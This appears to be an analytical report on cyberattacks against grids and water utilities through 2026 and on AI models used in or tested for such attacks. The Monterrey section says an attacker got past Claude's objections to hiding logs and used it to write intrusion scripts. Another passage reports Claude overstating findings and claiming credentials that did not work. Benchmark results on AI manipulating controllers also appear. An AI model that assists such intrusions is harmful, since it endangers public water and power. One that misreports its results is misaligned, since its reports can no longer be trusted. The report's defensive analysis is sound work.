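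A weeks-long blackout requires either damage to equipment that is slow to replace or repeated destruction that outpaces repairs. The largest transformers, for example, are built to order and may take a year or more to deliver. Repeated destruction has outpaced repairs in Ukraine, where Russian missiles and drones have caused far longer blackouts than Russian hackers have. *Russian hackers target Kyiv electric utility website amid widespread power outages* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes how hackers defaced the website of Kyiv's electricity distribution company during prolonged outages caused by the strikes, making it harder for residents to find out when they would have power.

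Size and variety also make a wide attack on the grid more laborious. Each way in usually leads to only a small part of the grid, and an attacker who has studied one company's system must start again at the next. The US grid has over 7,300 power plants and more than 600,000 miles of high-voltage lines, according to *Iran Conflict Heightens Cyber Threats to U.S. Energy Infrastructure* (2026) from CSIS, a Washington think tank. CSIS counts this scale and fragmentation as a weakness, and it is right that many owners mean many poorly defended ways in.

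That protection weakens when sites resemble one another. The Polish farms had similar equipment and often the same default passwords, which let the attackers hit at least 30 of them in a day, with some of the damage automated. A country that adds thousands of small generators from a few suppliers could make such an attack easier to repeat on a larger scale. Polish grid companies typically required each farm to communicate with them over a serial link, which CERT Polska says made a break-in at a farm less likely to spread to the grid company.

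### How often do attacks have physical effects?

Waterfall Security Solutions, which sells equipment for protecting industrial networks, counted 57 cyberattacks with physical impact worldwide in 2025, according to TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*. In earlier annual reports, it counted 68 for 2023 and 76 for 2024, and attributed most of the incidents to ransomware. These figures cover all industries, not just energy, and ransomware often stops production without compromising a controller, as in the Colonial Pipeline case. The fall from 76 to 57 is therefore better evidence of a change in ransomware attacks on factories than of a change in the danger to power grids.

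Dragos, which also sells industrial security, sees a different trend. Its 2026 report describes several groups moving beyond reconnaissance to study how particular processes work and how to disrupt them. This is evidence of preparation, which can increase even while the number of physically damaging attacks falls.

Both kinds of count miss incidents that nobody recognises or reports. The smaller Polish plant first blamed a contractor, and the public learned seven months later that attackers had stopped its turbine. According to the Telegraph's government source, the British generator was well below the size at which operators must report cyber incidents. The public learned of its shutdown from a newspaper a month later.

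## What have cyberattacks on water utilities done?

Cyberattacks on water utilities have spilled sewage, stopped pumps and lowered pressure in water mains, and officials have had to tell residents to boil their water. No publicly documented attack has poisoned a public supply. The largest known wave began in the United States in late July 2026, when attackers locked utilities out of controllers reachable from the internet. Most affected towns kept their water because staff ran the pumps by hand.

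### Maroochy, Oldsmar and Aliquippa

In early 2000, pumps in the sewage system of Maroochy Shire, on Australia's Queensland coast, failed to run when they should, and alarms did not reach the control centre. Staff looked for faults in the new radio equipment until an engineer monitoring the signals concluded that a person was causing the trouble. Vitek Boden, who had worked for the contractor that installed the system and had been turned down for a job with the council, was sending commands by radio from his car. He released about 800,000 litres of raw sewage into parks, rivers and the grounds of a hotel, and a court sentenced him to two years in prison. The system had no internet connection, and Boden needed only a suitable radio and his knowledge of the equipment to attack it.

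The best-known water incident may not have been an attack. In February 2021, an operator at the treatment plant in Oldsmar, Florida, reported that somebody had taken over his screen and raised the setpoint for sodium hydroxide, which reduces the water's acidity, from 100 to 11,100 parts per million. The operator immediately changed it back. The county sheriff announced that the plant had been hacked, and the case became a standard example of an attempted poisoning. In 2023, a former city manager said that the operator had probably caused the change himself, and the FBI said it could not confirm that a targeted intrusion had started the incident. Oldsmar is poor evidence of what hackers can do. Even on the sheriff's account, the water would have taken more than a day to reach customers, and sensors would have checked it on the way.

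In November 2023, the Iran-linked group CyberAv3ngers began breaking into controllers made by Unitronics, an Israeli company. FBI and CISA's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026) reports at least 75 compromised devices in water and other sectors. At Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, the attackers reportedly shut down a pump on a drinking-water supply line, according to Sophos' *Iranian Cyber Av3ngers Compromise Unitronics Systems*, and put an anti-Israel message on the equipment's screen. Staff switched to manual control. An attack on a small rural scheme in the west of Ireland left its customers without water for two days.

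### The campaign of spring 2026

That advisory, which the FBI, CISA and four other US agencies published on 7 April 2026, mainly described a newer campaign and mentioned the Unitronics attacks only as background. Since at least March, shortly after the United States went to war with Iran, a group that the agencies judged to be Iranian-affiliated had been accessing internet-exposed controllers at water utilities, energy companies and local governments. The FBI and CISA reported that the intruders copied project files, which hold a controller's program and settings, and falsified the readings on operators' screens. Some victims suffered disruption and financial loss.

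The first version of the advisory covered Rockwell Automation's controllers and warned that other makes might be at risk. On 22 July, the FBI and CISA updated it to confirm that the group was also targeting Schneider Electric and Siemens equipment. The update added that the attackers had altered or deleted parts of controllers' programs and disabled critical shutdown and alarm functions. At one victim, the altered program still ran the equipment but overrode the instructions that kept the process within safe limits.

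If the same thing happened at the hilltop tank, the pump would fill the tank as usual, and nothing would look wrong until the water passed 5 metres and kept rising. This kind of tampering is less disruptive than a lockout but more dangerous, because an operator who sees a normal level on the screen has no reason to send somebody to look, as they would if the screen went blank. The agencies did not report any accidents caused by such tampering.

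### The wave that began in late July

On 26 and 27 July, attackers disrupted water and wastewater operations in more than 30 Minnesota communities, according to Tenable's *Coordinated "cyberattack" on U.S. water utilities*. Braham, Plymouth, South St. Paul and Maple Plain publicly disclosed that they were affected. By 30 July, when the FBI and EPA issued a public warning, utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents.

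The attackers mostly changed controllers' network addresses and set new passwords on them. Control centres find controllers by address, so the first change meant operators could no longer see what was happening at the site and, in some cases, could no longer control it. The new passwords stopped staff from restoring the old settings. The FBI and EPA said they had seen only two models attacked this way, both made by Rockwell. At least one organisation also found altered programs, after staff noticed that the logic differed between sites that should have matched.

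Utilities reported lost pressure and flooding to the FBI. CISA reported boil-water notices and "sustained manual operations", and said that the attackers were targeting water organisations of all sizes. A utility locked out of a controller might have to reset it and reload its program from a clean copy. WaterISAC, through which American water utilities share security warnings, advised them in *CISA Issues Alert Urging Water and Wastewater Utilities to Protect OT* (2026) to keep their own copy, because otherwise the integrator may have the only one.

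Rob Lee, who runs Dragos, said he could not recall another case with so many simultaneous targets and real operational effects. He also said he knew of victims outside the water sector (McLaughlin, 2026, *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*).

The number of utilities the attackers hit is uncertain. *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems* (Musheno, 2026) combined press reports with analysis by CSIS. The resulting count, reproduced in Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Iran’s Cyberattack on American Water Infrastructure* (2026), comes to 55 attacks in nine states: 36 in Minnesota, nine in Michigan, three in Georgia, two in New Jersey and one each in Alabama, South Dakota, Oregon, Arkansas and Utah.

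On 21 August, CISA published a higher figure, saying it had observed malicious activity in July against "over 100 internet-exposed systems" in the water sector (quoted in Food Manufacturing's *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks*). At least 12 states had reported such activity, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026). That headline treats each exposed system as a separate utility, but a single utility can have several exposed controllers. CISA's figure also covers the whole of July and counts targets, some of which may have suffered no disruption. The two totals are therefore compatible, and neither is a count of utilities that lost control of a pump.

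### Why the effects differed from town to town

| Place | What failed | How staff responded | Effect on the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpena Township, Michigan | Remote monitoring | They later restored it | None; water and sewer service continued |
| New Jersey utilities | Remote monitoring | They went out and ran the systems by hand | None |
| Braham, Minnesota | A pump at the treatment plant | They used stored water, then ran the pump by hand | The city asked residents to save water |
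| Clayton County, Georgia | A pump station, in the middle of the night | Not public | Officials told residents to boil their water |

The FBI and EPA attributed the variation to each controller's model and function, whether it monitored or controlled equipment, and whether staff could switch to manual operation.

A controller that only reports a tank's depth can go offline without affecting the flow of water. Something like this seems to have happened in Alpena Township, where an attack on 27 July interrupted remote monitoring but not service, according to DysruptionHub's *Alpena Township, Michigan, restores water and sewer monitoring after cyberattack* (2026).

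A controller that runs a pump may also keep working if it loses its connection, as the one at the hilltop tank would. But some pumps are far from the tank they fill and receive its level over the network. If that link fails, the pump may stop or keep running into a full tank, depending on the default its engineers chose. A lost connection can therefore cause flooding or loss of pressure, although the FBI has not published the mechanism at any particular site.

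Staff can often bypass a controller because many pump panels have a switch that runs the motor by hand. Municipal crews in New Jersey did this at the affected sites and service continued, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Running pumps by hand ties up workers until the controller works again, since someone has to check the level and stop the pump in time.

The amount of stored water determines how long they have to get there. Braham has about 1,700 residents. If each used 300 litres a day, the town would need about 21 cubic metres an hour, and a tank holding 200 cubic metres would last more than nine hours. The consumption and tank size are assumptions for illustration. Braham's operator discovered the stopped pump on a Monday morning, and workers restored the flow within a couple of hours, McLaughlin reports. A utility with little storage, or one that discovers the failure at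 night, has much less room for delay.

The most serious attack was in Clayton County, Georgia. Attackers locked out the operators and shut down a pump station, and pressure in the mains dropped, according to Small Wars Journal's summary of the CSIS findings. CSIS graded that attack as medium and all the others as medium-low or low.

### Why low pressure is a health risk

Water mains have leaky cracks and joints, but the pressure inside normally pushes water out and keeps dirt from getting in. If the pressure falls far enough, the flow can reverse, and the FBI and EPA warn that untreated groundwater could then seep into the pipes. That groundwater may carry bacteria and viruses because sewers often run along the same streets.

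Every metre of water height adds about 9.8 kilopascals of pressure. If the water surface in the hilltop tank is 40 metres above a street, the main under that street is at about 390 kilopascals when the water is still. Groundwater standing 2 metres above the main presses inward at about 20 kilopascals. The margin is normally wide, but it is smaller in a pipe near the top of the hill and shrinks quickly when a fire crew opens a hydrant while the pumps are off. A pump that stops suddenly can also send a brief wave of low pressure along the pipe. Many US states treat 20 pounds per square inch, about 140 kilopascals, as the minimum, which leaves room for such dips.

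Low pressure can also draw liquid back from customers' plumbing, for instance through a garden hose left in a bucket of weedkiller. Boiling the water kills microbes but does not remove chemicals.

Utilities usually issue a boil-water notice as soon as pressure drops too far, before anybody knows whether anything has entered the pipes, so a notice is not evidence that the water was contaminated. They lift it once the pressure is back and samples show no sign of contamination. Standard bacterial tests take about a day, so a pump that stops for an hour can leave thousands of people boiling water until the next day or later.

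### What did not happen

Officials have reported no illness or confirmed contamination of drinking water from the July wave. Michigan officials said the incidents there did not affect water quality, according to Municipal Sewer & Water's *Cyberattacks target water systems in multiple states* (2026), and Minnesota and New Jersey gave similar assurances. There are no public reports that the attackers changed chemical doses or wrecked equipment. Maple Plain declared a state of emergency but soon decided the immediate threat had passed.

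The attacks also targeted only a small part of the sector. The United States has more than 150,000 water systems, about a third of which serve residents year-round. Even if each of the 100 or so targets CISA reported belonged to a different residential system, they would make up about 0.2 per cent of those systems.

The FBI has reported flooding and lost pressure from the attacks, and CISA has mentioned boil-water notices. CISA's statement in August that none of the attacks had caused significant disruption therefore makes sense only if "significant" refers to the country as a whole. Residents of Clayton County might have considered the disruption significant. SecureWorld took the statement to mean that the attacks were largely attempts at reconnaissance and access, which doesn't fit the reported effects.

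Attackers have tried to do worse elsewhere. CSIS's *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question* lists an April 2020 attempt by Iran to raise chlorine levels in Israel's water supply. A water operator in Vermont told McLaughlin that poisoning water remotely might be difficult. For example, an intruder in a remote pump station usually cannot reach the chemical dosing at the treatment plant.

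The 30 July notices from CISA and from the FBI and EPA did not mention AI. The attackers had little need for it because they were exploiting exposed equipment with weak passwords or none. In August, however, federal agencies warned that attackers were using AI to write scripts to attack Siemens controllers, according to SC Media's *Over 100 US water utilities had cyberattacks in July, says CISA*.

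### How firm is the attribution to Iran?

The US government has formally attributed the spring campaign, but not the July wave, to an Iranian-affiliated group. The two are easy to confuse because the advisory's update came out on 22 July, five days before utilities began reporting the new attacks to the FBI. On 30 July, the FBI and EPA referred only to "malicious cyber actors" and named no country.

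Anonymous officials went further, at first telling reporters that Iran was likely responsible but that the intelligence agencies had not reached a definite conclusion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Several states report cyberattacks as spy agencies suspect Iran is targeting water* (2026). President Trump rejected the idea and blamed Minnesota's government, while the state's governor, Tim Walz, blamed Iran. By 10 August, the agencies were confident that Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) was behind the campaign, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Water systems are ripe for cyberattacks, experts warn after suspected Iranian hacks* (2026). They said one reason for the lack of a formal statement was continuing debate over which IRGC group was involved. One of them added that officials might be reluctant to contradict the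 president.

TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* still described the attribution as uncertain on 27 August, and the US appears to have issued no formal statement by early December.

CSIS says that CyberAv3ngers claimed the attacks, but McLaughlin reported on 12 August that neither the Iranian government nor the well-known Iranian groups had taken credit. A claim would not prove much, since CSIS notes that Iranian groups publicise attacks whose effects may be false or exaggerated.

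CSIS also cites Iran's repeated attacks on water systems in Israel and the United States as evidence. This is reasonable, but an analyst at WaterISAC described the July methods as unsophisticated, so almost anyone could copy them. The July attackers also targeted different Rockwell models from those in the advisory, and mostly locked operators out instead of quietly changing programs. Iran remains the most likely culprit, mainly because of the timing and because of intelligence that officials have described but outsiders cannot check.

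On 30 November, Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, published new evidence about CyberAv3ngers, summarised in ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026). Between January 2025 and July 2026, the group leased servers in Europe and installed several manufacturers' own engineering software on them. Its targets included American water utilities and the British energy sector. Because this software was legitimate, the group's connections looked much like an engineer's, and there was no malware for security software to catch. The findings show that the group had the means to attack American water utilities and was active when the wave began, but not that it carried out the July attacks.

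Analysts who accept that Iran was responsible disagree about why the damage was so limited. Small Wars Journal sets out two views, that Iran was holding back while sending a warning, or that it was close to the limit of its abilities. The changes to safety functions that federal agencies described on 22 July favour the first view, if the same people were behind both campaigns.

Small Wars Journal suggests that the attackers concentrated on Minnesota because of its prominence in the year's elections. A simpler possible explanation is that one contractor, like those behind the similar set-ups that the FBI and EPA noticed, had many customers in the state. The attackers could then have hit a cluster of towns without knowing where they were. Braham's mayor, Nate George, similarly told McLaughlin that the attackers were after vulnerable technology and not his city in particular.

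The water sector has adversaries besides Iran. In late August, attackers leaked nearly 850,000 files from Micro-Comm, a company that supplies control systems to water utilities. SC Media reports that a ransomware group called Barracuda, which says it works for profit and has no government sponsor, claimed responsibility. One security specialist quoted in the article fears that the files include customers' configurations, which would help an attacker learn how particular towns had set up their equipment.

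## In which attacks on infrastructure has AI been used?

Investigators have documented AI use most thoroughly in an intrusion at a Mexican water utility, where the attacker tried but failed to enter the control systems. US agencies have since warned that attackers are using AI-generated scripts against Siemens controllers. Polish investigators also suspect that AI wrote part of the software used to wipe a manufacturer's computers. None of this evidence links AI to a physical disruption.

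| Case | What AI reportedly did | Effect | Evidence of AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monterrey water utility, Mexico, January 2026 | Much of the technical work | Attacker broke into the office network but failed to enter OT | Strong: recovered scripts and chats, and action by both AI companies |
| Siemens controllers in the US, August 2026 | Wrote scripts for reconnaissance and testing | No reported disruption | Moderate: five agencies agree but do not explain how they know |
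| Polish manufacturer, December 2025 | Wrote part of a data-wiping script | Attack on office computers | Moderate: the style of the code |
| US water utilities, July 2026 | Nothing established | Lost pressure, flooding, boil-water notices | None public |

### The Monterrey water utility

In late February 2026, the Israeli start-up Gambit Security recovered a large collection of material from an attack on Mexican government organisations that had begun in December 2025. The victims included the water and drainage utility for the Monterrey metropolitan area, so Gambit asked Dragos for help with that intrusion. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes more than 350 artifacts, most of them AI-generated malicious scripts.

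The attacker used Anthropic's Claude to plan the intrusion and to write, test and correct the attack software, and used OpenAI's GPT models to sort the collected data and summarise it in Spanish. The main script Claude wrote was 17,000 lines long, and Dragos found that it relied on publicly documented techniques. The advantage was speed, because the attacker could report a failure and have a corrected tool within hours, which Dragos estimates would traditionally take days or weeks.

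The attacker was already inside the utility's office network in January when they asked Claude to survey it. Claude found a server that passes data between the control systems and the office and lets staff monitor and control equipment. Although the attacker had given it no information about industrial systems, Claude identified the server as a valuable target and a likely way into OT. It then consulted the vendor's documentation and ran an automated attempt to guess the password. The attempt failed, and Dragos found no further evidence that the attacker had entered the OT network.

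The evidence that AI did this work is unusually good. Two security companies examined the material, and OpenAI confirmed that the attacker had used one of its models. The scale of the wider theft is less certain. According to SC Media, Gambit found that the attackers stole nearly 195 million taxpayer records, among other files, but Mexico's tax authority and electoral institute both dismissed the reported breach. Their denials concern the government data, not whether AI wrote the scripts.

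Dragos also says that the attacker showed no meaningful knowledge of OT. This is a reasonable inference, but it relies on the absence of such knowledge from what the attacker wrote. An experienced engineer who let Claude do the searching might have left a similar record. Dragos could not identify the attacker or connect the intrusion to any group it tracks.

It is also hard to say how much difference Claude made in finding the server. A person with no industrial background might have overlooked it or failed to see why it mattered. But attackers who want control systems can find them without AI, and the intruders at the large Polish heat and power plant looked for systems with "scada" in their names. Dragos says that Claude found the server within hours and that manual work would have taken considerably longer, but that comparison is based on specialists' experience, not on a test of the same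 search without AI.

Dragos, which sells monitoring for industrial networks, concludes from the case that utilities need monitoring as well as preventive controls. It also says that current models give attackers no new capabilities specific to industrial systems, and that it has not seen autonomous AI compromising and disrupting infrastructure in real intrusions. These two statements are more persuasive because Dragos has an interest in making the threat sound serious.

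### The warning about Siemens controllers

On 19 August 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA published a joint advisory, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (AA26-231A). It reports that attackers were using AI to write scripts from public information about these widely used controllers. They disguised the scripts as legitimate monitoring tools and looked for poorly protected equipment exposed to the internet. Their main targets included manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and commercial buildings.

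The agencies describe the purpose as "reconnaissance and capability development", meaning that the attackers were studying possible targets and improving their tools. The agencies think the attackers were probably preparing to disrupt infrastructure later.

The advisory lists equipment damage, safety incidents and interrupted public services as possible consequences of unauthorised access, but it describes no plant where they happened and does not count victims. The attackers both read and wrote data on controllers. The agencies suggest that the attackers may have been gathering information, testing their capabilities or preparing for a later attack. A controller can accept a change that has no effect on the process, so a successful write shows only access, and investigators need evidence from the process itself to show disruption.

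According to the advisory, AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to develop working attack scripts. The agencies give no measurements to support this, and they do not say how they established that AI wrote the scripts. They may have a good reason for withholding that, such as protecting an intelligence source. The agreement of five agencies still carries weight, but outsiders cannot check the finding as they can some of the Monterrey evidence.

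The advisory also does not name an attacker. *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) reports that several of the agencies referred questions to the White House and the NSA, which did not reply before publication. Brian Proctor, the head of Frenos, which tests the security of industrial systems, told Greig that the activity was "the first half of an effects operation". His description fits the agencies' assessment, but the second half is his prediction.

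### The July water attacks and the autumn

Public evidence does not show that AI was behind the July attacks on American water utilities. Kurt Gaudette, head of intelligence at Dragos, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the Minnesota attacks followed a pattern of targeting small utilities with exposed controllers and default passwords. He called them "very low-hanging fruit".

Some coverage blurred the distinction between the Siemens warning and the water attacks by reporting them together. Sabin (2026), in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*, wrote that the AI-generated script targeted a device that had played a key role in the water attacks. But the FBI and EPA had seen only two controller models attacked in the July wave, both made by Rockwell. Iran-linked attackers did target Siemens equipment in the spring campaign, so the same people could have been behind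 that campaign, the July wave and the script, but the August advisory does not say that they were.

CPO Magazine reports, apparently citing CISA, that attackers on water systems frequently use AI to write scripts for breaking in. CISA's notice of 30 July did not mention AI. Even if CISA has since made this claim, it is about attackers in general and would not show that AI-written code was used at any of the utilities hit in July.

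In October, attackers tampered with refrigeration controllers at hundreds of French supermarkets, apparently to spoil the food. The Hacker News' *Iran-Linked Hackers Escalate Campaign* (2026) links the attacks to CyberAv3ngers and describes the controllers as poorly secured. Poor security is enough to explain how the attackers got in, though AI may still have helped them prepare.

### How investigators infer AI use

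A command sent to a pump controller looks the same whether AI or a person wrote it, so investigators have to find evidence of AI elsewhere, usually in the attacker's own files, the style of the code or an AI company's records.

**Recovered conversations** are the most informative because they show what the attacker asked for and what the model produced. Without the transcript in the Mexican case, investigators would have known only that the scripts existed. In the transcript, which Gambit supplied and Claims Journal (2026) quoted, Claude objected when the attacker asked it to hide the activity: "Specific instructions about deleting logs and hiding history are red flags." The attacker later got past these objections.

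But a conversation does not prove what happened on the victim's network, because the model may report a success that never occurred. In November 2025, Anthropic described an espionage campaign in which Claude had overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained login details that did not work. An attacker may also never run a script that the model wrote. Investigators need the victim's logs to check, but the victim may have kept none or may refuse to share them. The company that finds the files also chooses which extracts to publish.

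**Code style** is weaker evidence. CERT Polska used it to examine the script that wiped data at the Polish manufacturer. One function was laid out differently from the rest and contained nonsensical comments that a human programmer would be unlikely to write. It also appeared to use a time-saving method that made it slower. CERT Polska concluded that an AI model had probably generated the function, though elsewhere in the same report it says that AI probably generated most of the script.

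People write odd code comments too, and attackers often copy code from strangers. If the stranger used AI, the code will show signs of it even if the attacker did not use AI. If AI wrote 20 of every 100 malicious scripts, and a reviewer flagged 70 per cent of those but also 10 per cent of the human-written ones, the reviewer would flag 14 AI-written scripts and 8 human-written ones. More than a third of the flags would be wrong. These rates are invented, but false flags are a real problem wherever reviewers rely on style alone.

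Investigators are also likely to miss AI-written code, because an attacker can delete comments or tidy the layout, and compiling the code removes both anyway. The wiping software at the Polish energy sites was a compiled program, so the absence of such clues there is weak evidence that AI wasn't used. Style doesn't reveal who the attacker was either. CERT Polska found nothing distinctive enough for attribution in the script used against the manufacturer.

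Speed can also be misleading evidence of AI use. The August advisory tells operators to watch for connections whose timing suggests automated scripts rather than people. Such timing is a sensible sign of an intrusion, but ordinary scripts were automating attacks long before chatbots existed, as in the 2016 Kyiv blackout.

**Providers' records** can link conversations to an account, and sometimes to other accounts that the same person used, but they cover only the provider's own service. If an attacker downloads a model and runs it on their own computer, its developer has no record of the conversations. Legitimate work can also look much like an attack, since a security team investigating a break-in may ask a model to summarise the same kinds of files as the intruder did. A provider might therefore miss an attack or wrongly suspect a customer. Providers also decide how much to publish about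 misuse of their own products.

### What the AI companies have disclosed

The Monterrey attacker used models from two companies, and both have acknowledged the campaign. In *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*, Schneier quotes a press report that Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts involved.

In a statement in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos*, OpenAI stressed that the attacker had carried out the campaign with other companies' models. It said the attacker had used GPT-4.1 in parallel to analyse and summarise stolen material, and called this kind of work "inherently dual use" because defenders do it too. OpenAI also banned the accounts. Its description broadly agrees with Dragos' account of what each model did, but makes OpenAI's part sound more incidental. Dragos,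 by contrast, described the two models as a coordinated capability.

In October 2024, OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts linked to CyberAv3ngers, which had asked ChatGPT about industrial equipment and for help with code. OpenAI judged that the group had gained only limited help, which it could also have got from public tools without AI, so the uplift was very small. But OpenAI was assessing its own product, and the models of 2024 were much weaker than today's. The disclosure shows that the group most often suspected of the July attacks had tried AI well beforehand, but it is not evidence that the group used AI in July.

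Two reports from Anthropic describe larger intrusions, but these were aimed at information, and neither report describes an attack on a physical process. In August 2025, Anthropic described a Chinese attacker who had used Claude for months against Vietnamese critical infrastructure, including telecommunications companies. That November, it disclosed an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations around the world, including chemical manufacturers. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and said that only a few of the attempts succeeded.

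By October 2026, some AI companies were among the organisations offering infrastructure operators resources and cheaper security, according to *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026).

Banning accounts may do little to stop a determined attacker. Unit 42 links the Mexican campaign to a group that remained active until at least June 2026, about four months after the press reported Anthropic's bans.

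## How well do AI models attack control systems in tests?

Evidence from real attacks rarely shows how much of the work an AI model did, but in a test, researchers know what the model started with and can record every step. In tests published in 2026, the strongest models reached simulated control systems, held simulated processes in a harmful state and wrote complete attack plans. Most models did much worse, and most tests gave the model a head start and had nobody defending the system.

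### Reaching the control system

A cyber range is a simulated network for practising or testing attack and defence. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has one called Cooling Tower. The model starts already inside the network and must carry out a seven-step attack that passes through IT to reach OT. It succeeds only if it completes all seven steps.

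Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and AISI tested it. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model did not complete Cooling Tower. It got stuck in the IT part, so AISI cautioned that the result did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking OT. In the same tests, it was the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The Last Ones is a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours.

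By May, AISI had received a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of the same model. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, the first time any model had completed Cooling Tower. With only ten attempts, its true success rate on Cooling Tower is uncertain, and a standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 7 to 65 per cent.

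Later results on The Last Ones show that models have improved since May. Anthropic included AISI's tests of Claude Opus 5 in that model's system card, the safety document that accompanies a release. In the main result, quoted by the blogger onyxdigital in *It was in the system card*, Opus 5 completed The Last Ones in 8 of 10 attempts. AISI judged the model capable of attacking small, weakly secured company networks that it could already access.

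Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are further behind. NIST found that on the same range, the open-weight model Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable US models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 still completed the range once in 10 attempts. The gap matters to utilities because an AI company can ban an attacker's account but cannot take back a downloaded model.

Cooling Tower and The Last Ones are both undefended, and AISI's designers built in the weaknesses that make up each chain. AISI has since built a harder range, Zero Energy, which is a hardened company network with no planted attack path. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reported on 2 December that two OpenAI models had compromised it autonomously. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) identifies them as GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Zero Energy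 simulates an office network, so the result is not evidence of skill with industrial equipment, but it is evidence that models can succeed without a route planted by the test's designer. Mythos Preview had difficulty with the IT part of Cooling Tower in April, so progress on office networks also makes attacks on OT more feasible.

Booz Allen, a US consultancy that sells cyber security services, tested whether AI models could get from the edge of a network to moving machinery, using industrial equipment in an isolated laboratory. Townsend (2026) reports in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* that the models met every objective in eight scenarios. The systems were unfamiliar to the models, which adapted when something blocked them and moved physical equipment.

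In one scenario, a model reached the control network in just over 16 minutes (Daws, 2026, *Booz Allen tests reveal AI breached industrial controls in 16 minutes*). Timing began once the network's outer defences had been compromised, so the figure excludes the work of breaking in from the internet. It is still a warning to operators who expect to have days between an intrusion and an attempt on the controllers.

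### Moving the process

In PLCBench, Zhou and colleagues gave an AI agent a network connection to a PLC and told it to push the controlled process into a harmful state. They used four commercial PLCs from different manufacturers, each running a working control program, and simulated the plant on a computer to avoid physical damage.

The agent received the controller's address, a description of the process, the harmful goal and a limited set of live readings. It did not receive the control program, the protocol or a list of what each stored value affected. It had one hour and could take up to 100 actions. An attacker who found a controller exposed to the internet would be in a similar position, but would probably know less about what the equipment does.

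A run succeeded only if the harmful condition lasted 30 seconds without a break. The researchers judged this from the simulator's records, not the agent's claims. In the simplest of the four processes, a single tank, the goal was a level above 85 per cent. In the town's six-metre hilltop tank, that would be 5.1 metres, just above the 5 metres at which the pump should stop, so the tank would be too full but not overflowing.

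To validate the test, Zhou and colleagues also ran each set-up for an hour without an agent to confirm that the harmful condition never arose by itself. They then used a script given full details of the set-up to confirm that the condition was achievable.

Of the 240 runs, 75 succeeded, or 31.3 per cent. Most failures happened at one of two points:

- In 98 runs, the agent never obtained a valid reading from the controller.
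- In another 62, it changed a value that mattered to the process but did not hold the harmful condition for long enough.

Only five runs failed in between. Of the 142 runs with a valid reading, 137 went on to change a relevant value. The overall rate is the product of the rates at each stage:

142/240 × 137/142 × 75/137 ≈ 0.59 × 0.96 × 0.55 ≈ 0.31

The 96 per cent in the middle reflects the study's controller setup, which accepted changes from anyone who could communicate with the controllers. Many real controllers do the same. A plant that restricts changes would be harder for an agent to attack at this point, but the study did not test this.

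Almost all of the 98 early failures involved two of the four controllers. Agents got a reading in 24 of 120 runs on those two and in 118 of 120 on the other two. Zhou and colleagues advise against relying on unusual equipment like these two controllers for safety. They call the difficulty "friction" because the strongest model got past it on both controllers in at least some runs.

The average of 31.3 per cent hides large differences between the five models.

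| Model | Successful runs out of 48 | Success rate | Controller and process pairings with at least one success, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 38 | 79.2% | 16 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 15 | 31.3% | 10 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 9 | 18.8% | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8 | 16.7% | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 | 10.4% | 3 |

GPT-5.5 accounts for just over half of the successes. The other four models together succeeded in 37 of 192 runs, or 19 per cent. An attacker can choose which model to use, so GPT-5.5's success rate of 79 per cent is a better guide to what a capable attacker could have expected in this test than the 31 per cent rate across all five models. However, GPT-5.5 succeeded in all three repetitions in only 9 of the 16 pairings. This inconsistency matters less to an attacker with many targets than to one who needs a particular pump to fail on a particular day.

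Success also depended on the process. Agents succeeded in 25 of 60 runs on the single tank but only 11 of 60 on a set of four connected tanks, where they had to keep the level high in one tank and within a narrow band in another. In most of the failed four-tank runs where the agent changed a relevant value, it did not cause even a brief disturbance. This fits Assante and Lee's view that designed manipulation is much harder than crude disruption. Many water utilities, however, have plenty of equipment like the single tank.

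Giving the agent more detailed readings of the process also helped it. When Zhou and colleagues repeated 90 runs with these readings, successes rose from 38 to 57. They recommend that operators keep access to detailed monitoring data separate from permission to change settings, so that someone who obtains one does not automatically have the other.

### Knowing the equipment and planning an attack

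*CritBench* (Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, 2026), from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, tests some of the plant knowledge that Assante and Lee considered the hard part of an attack. Its 81 tasks are based on digital substations, where devices exchange measurements and commands over a network instead of through separate wires. In 30 tasks, the model answers questions about configuration files, for example by counting the protective devices. Another 30 use recordings of network traffic. In the remaining 21, the model works on a live software imitation of a substation device.

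Success meant a correct answer on questions, while on live tasks it usually meant that the imitation device ended up in the required state, such as with a breaker switched, regardless of the result given in the model's output.

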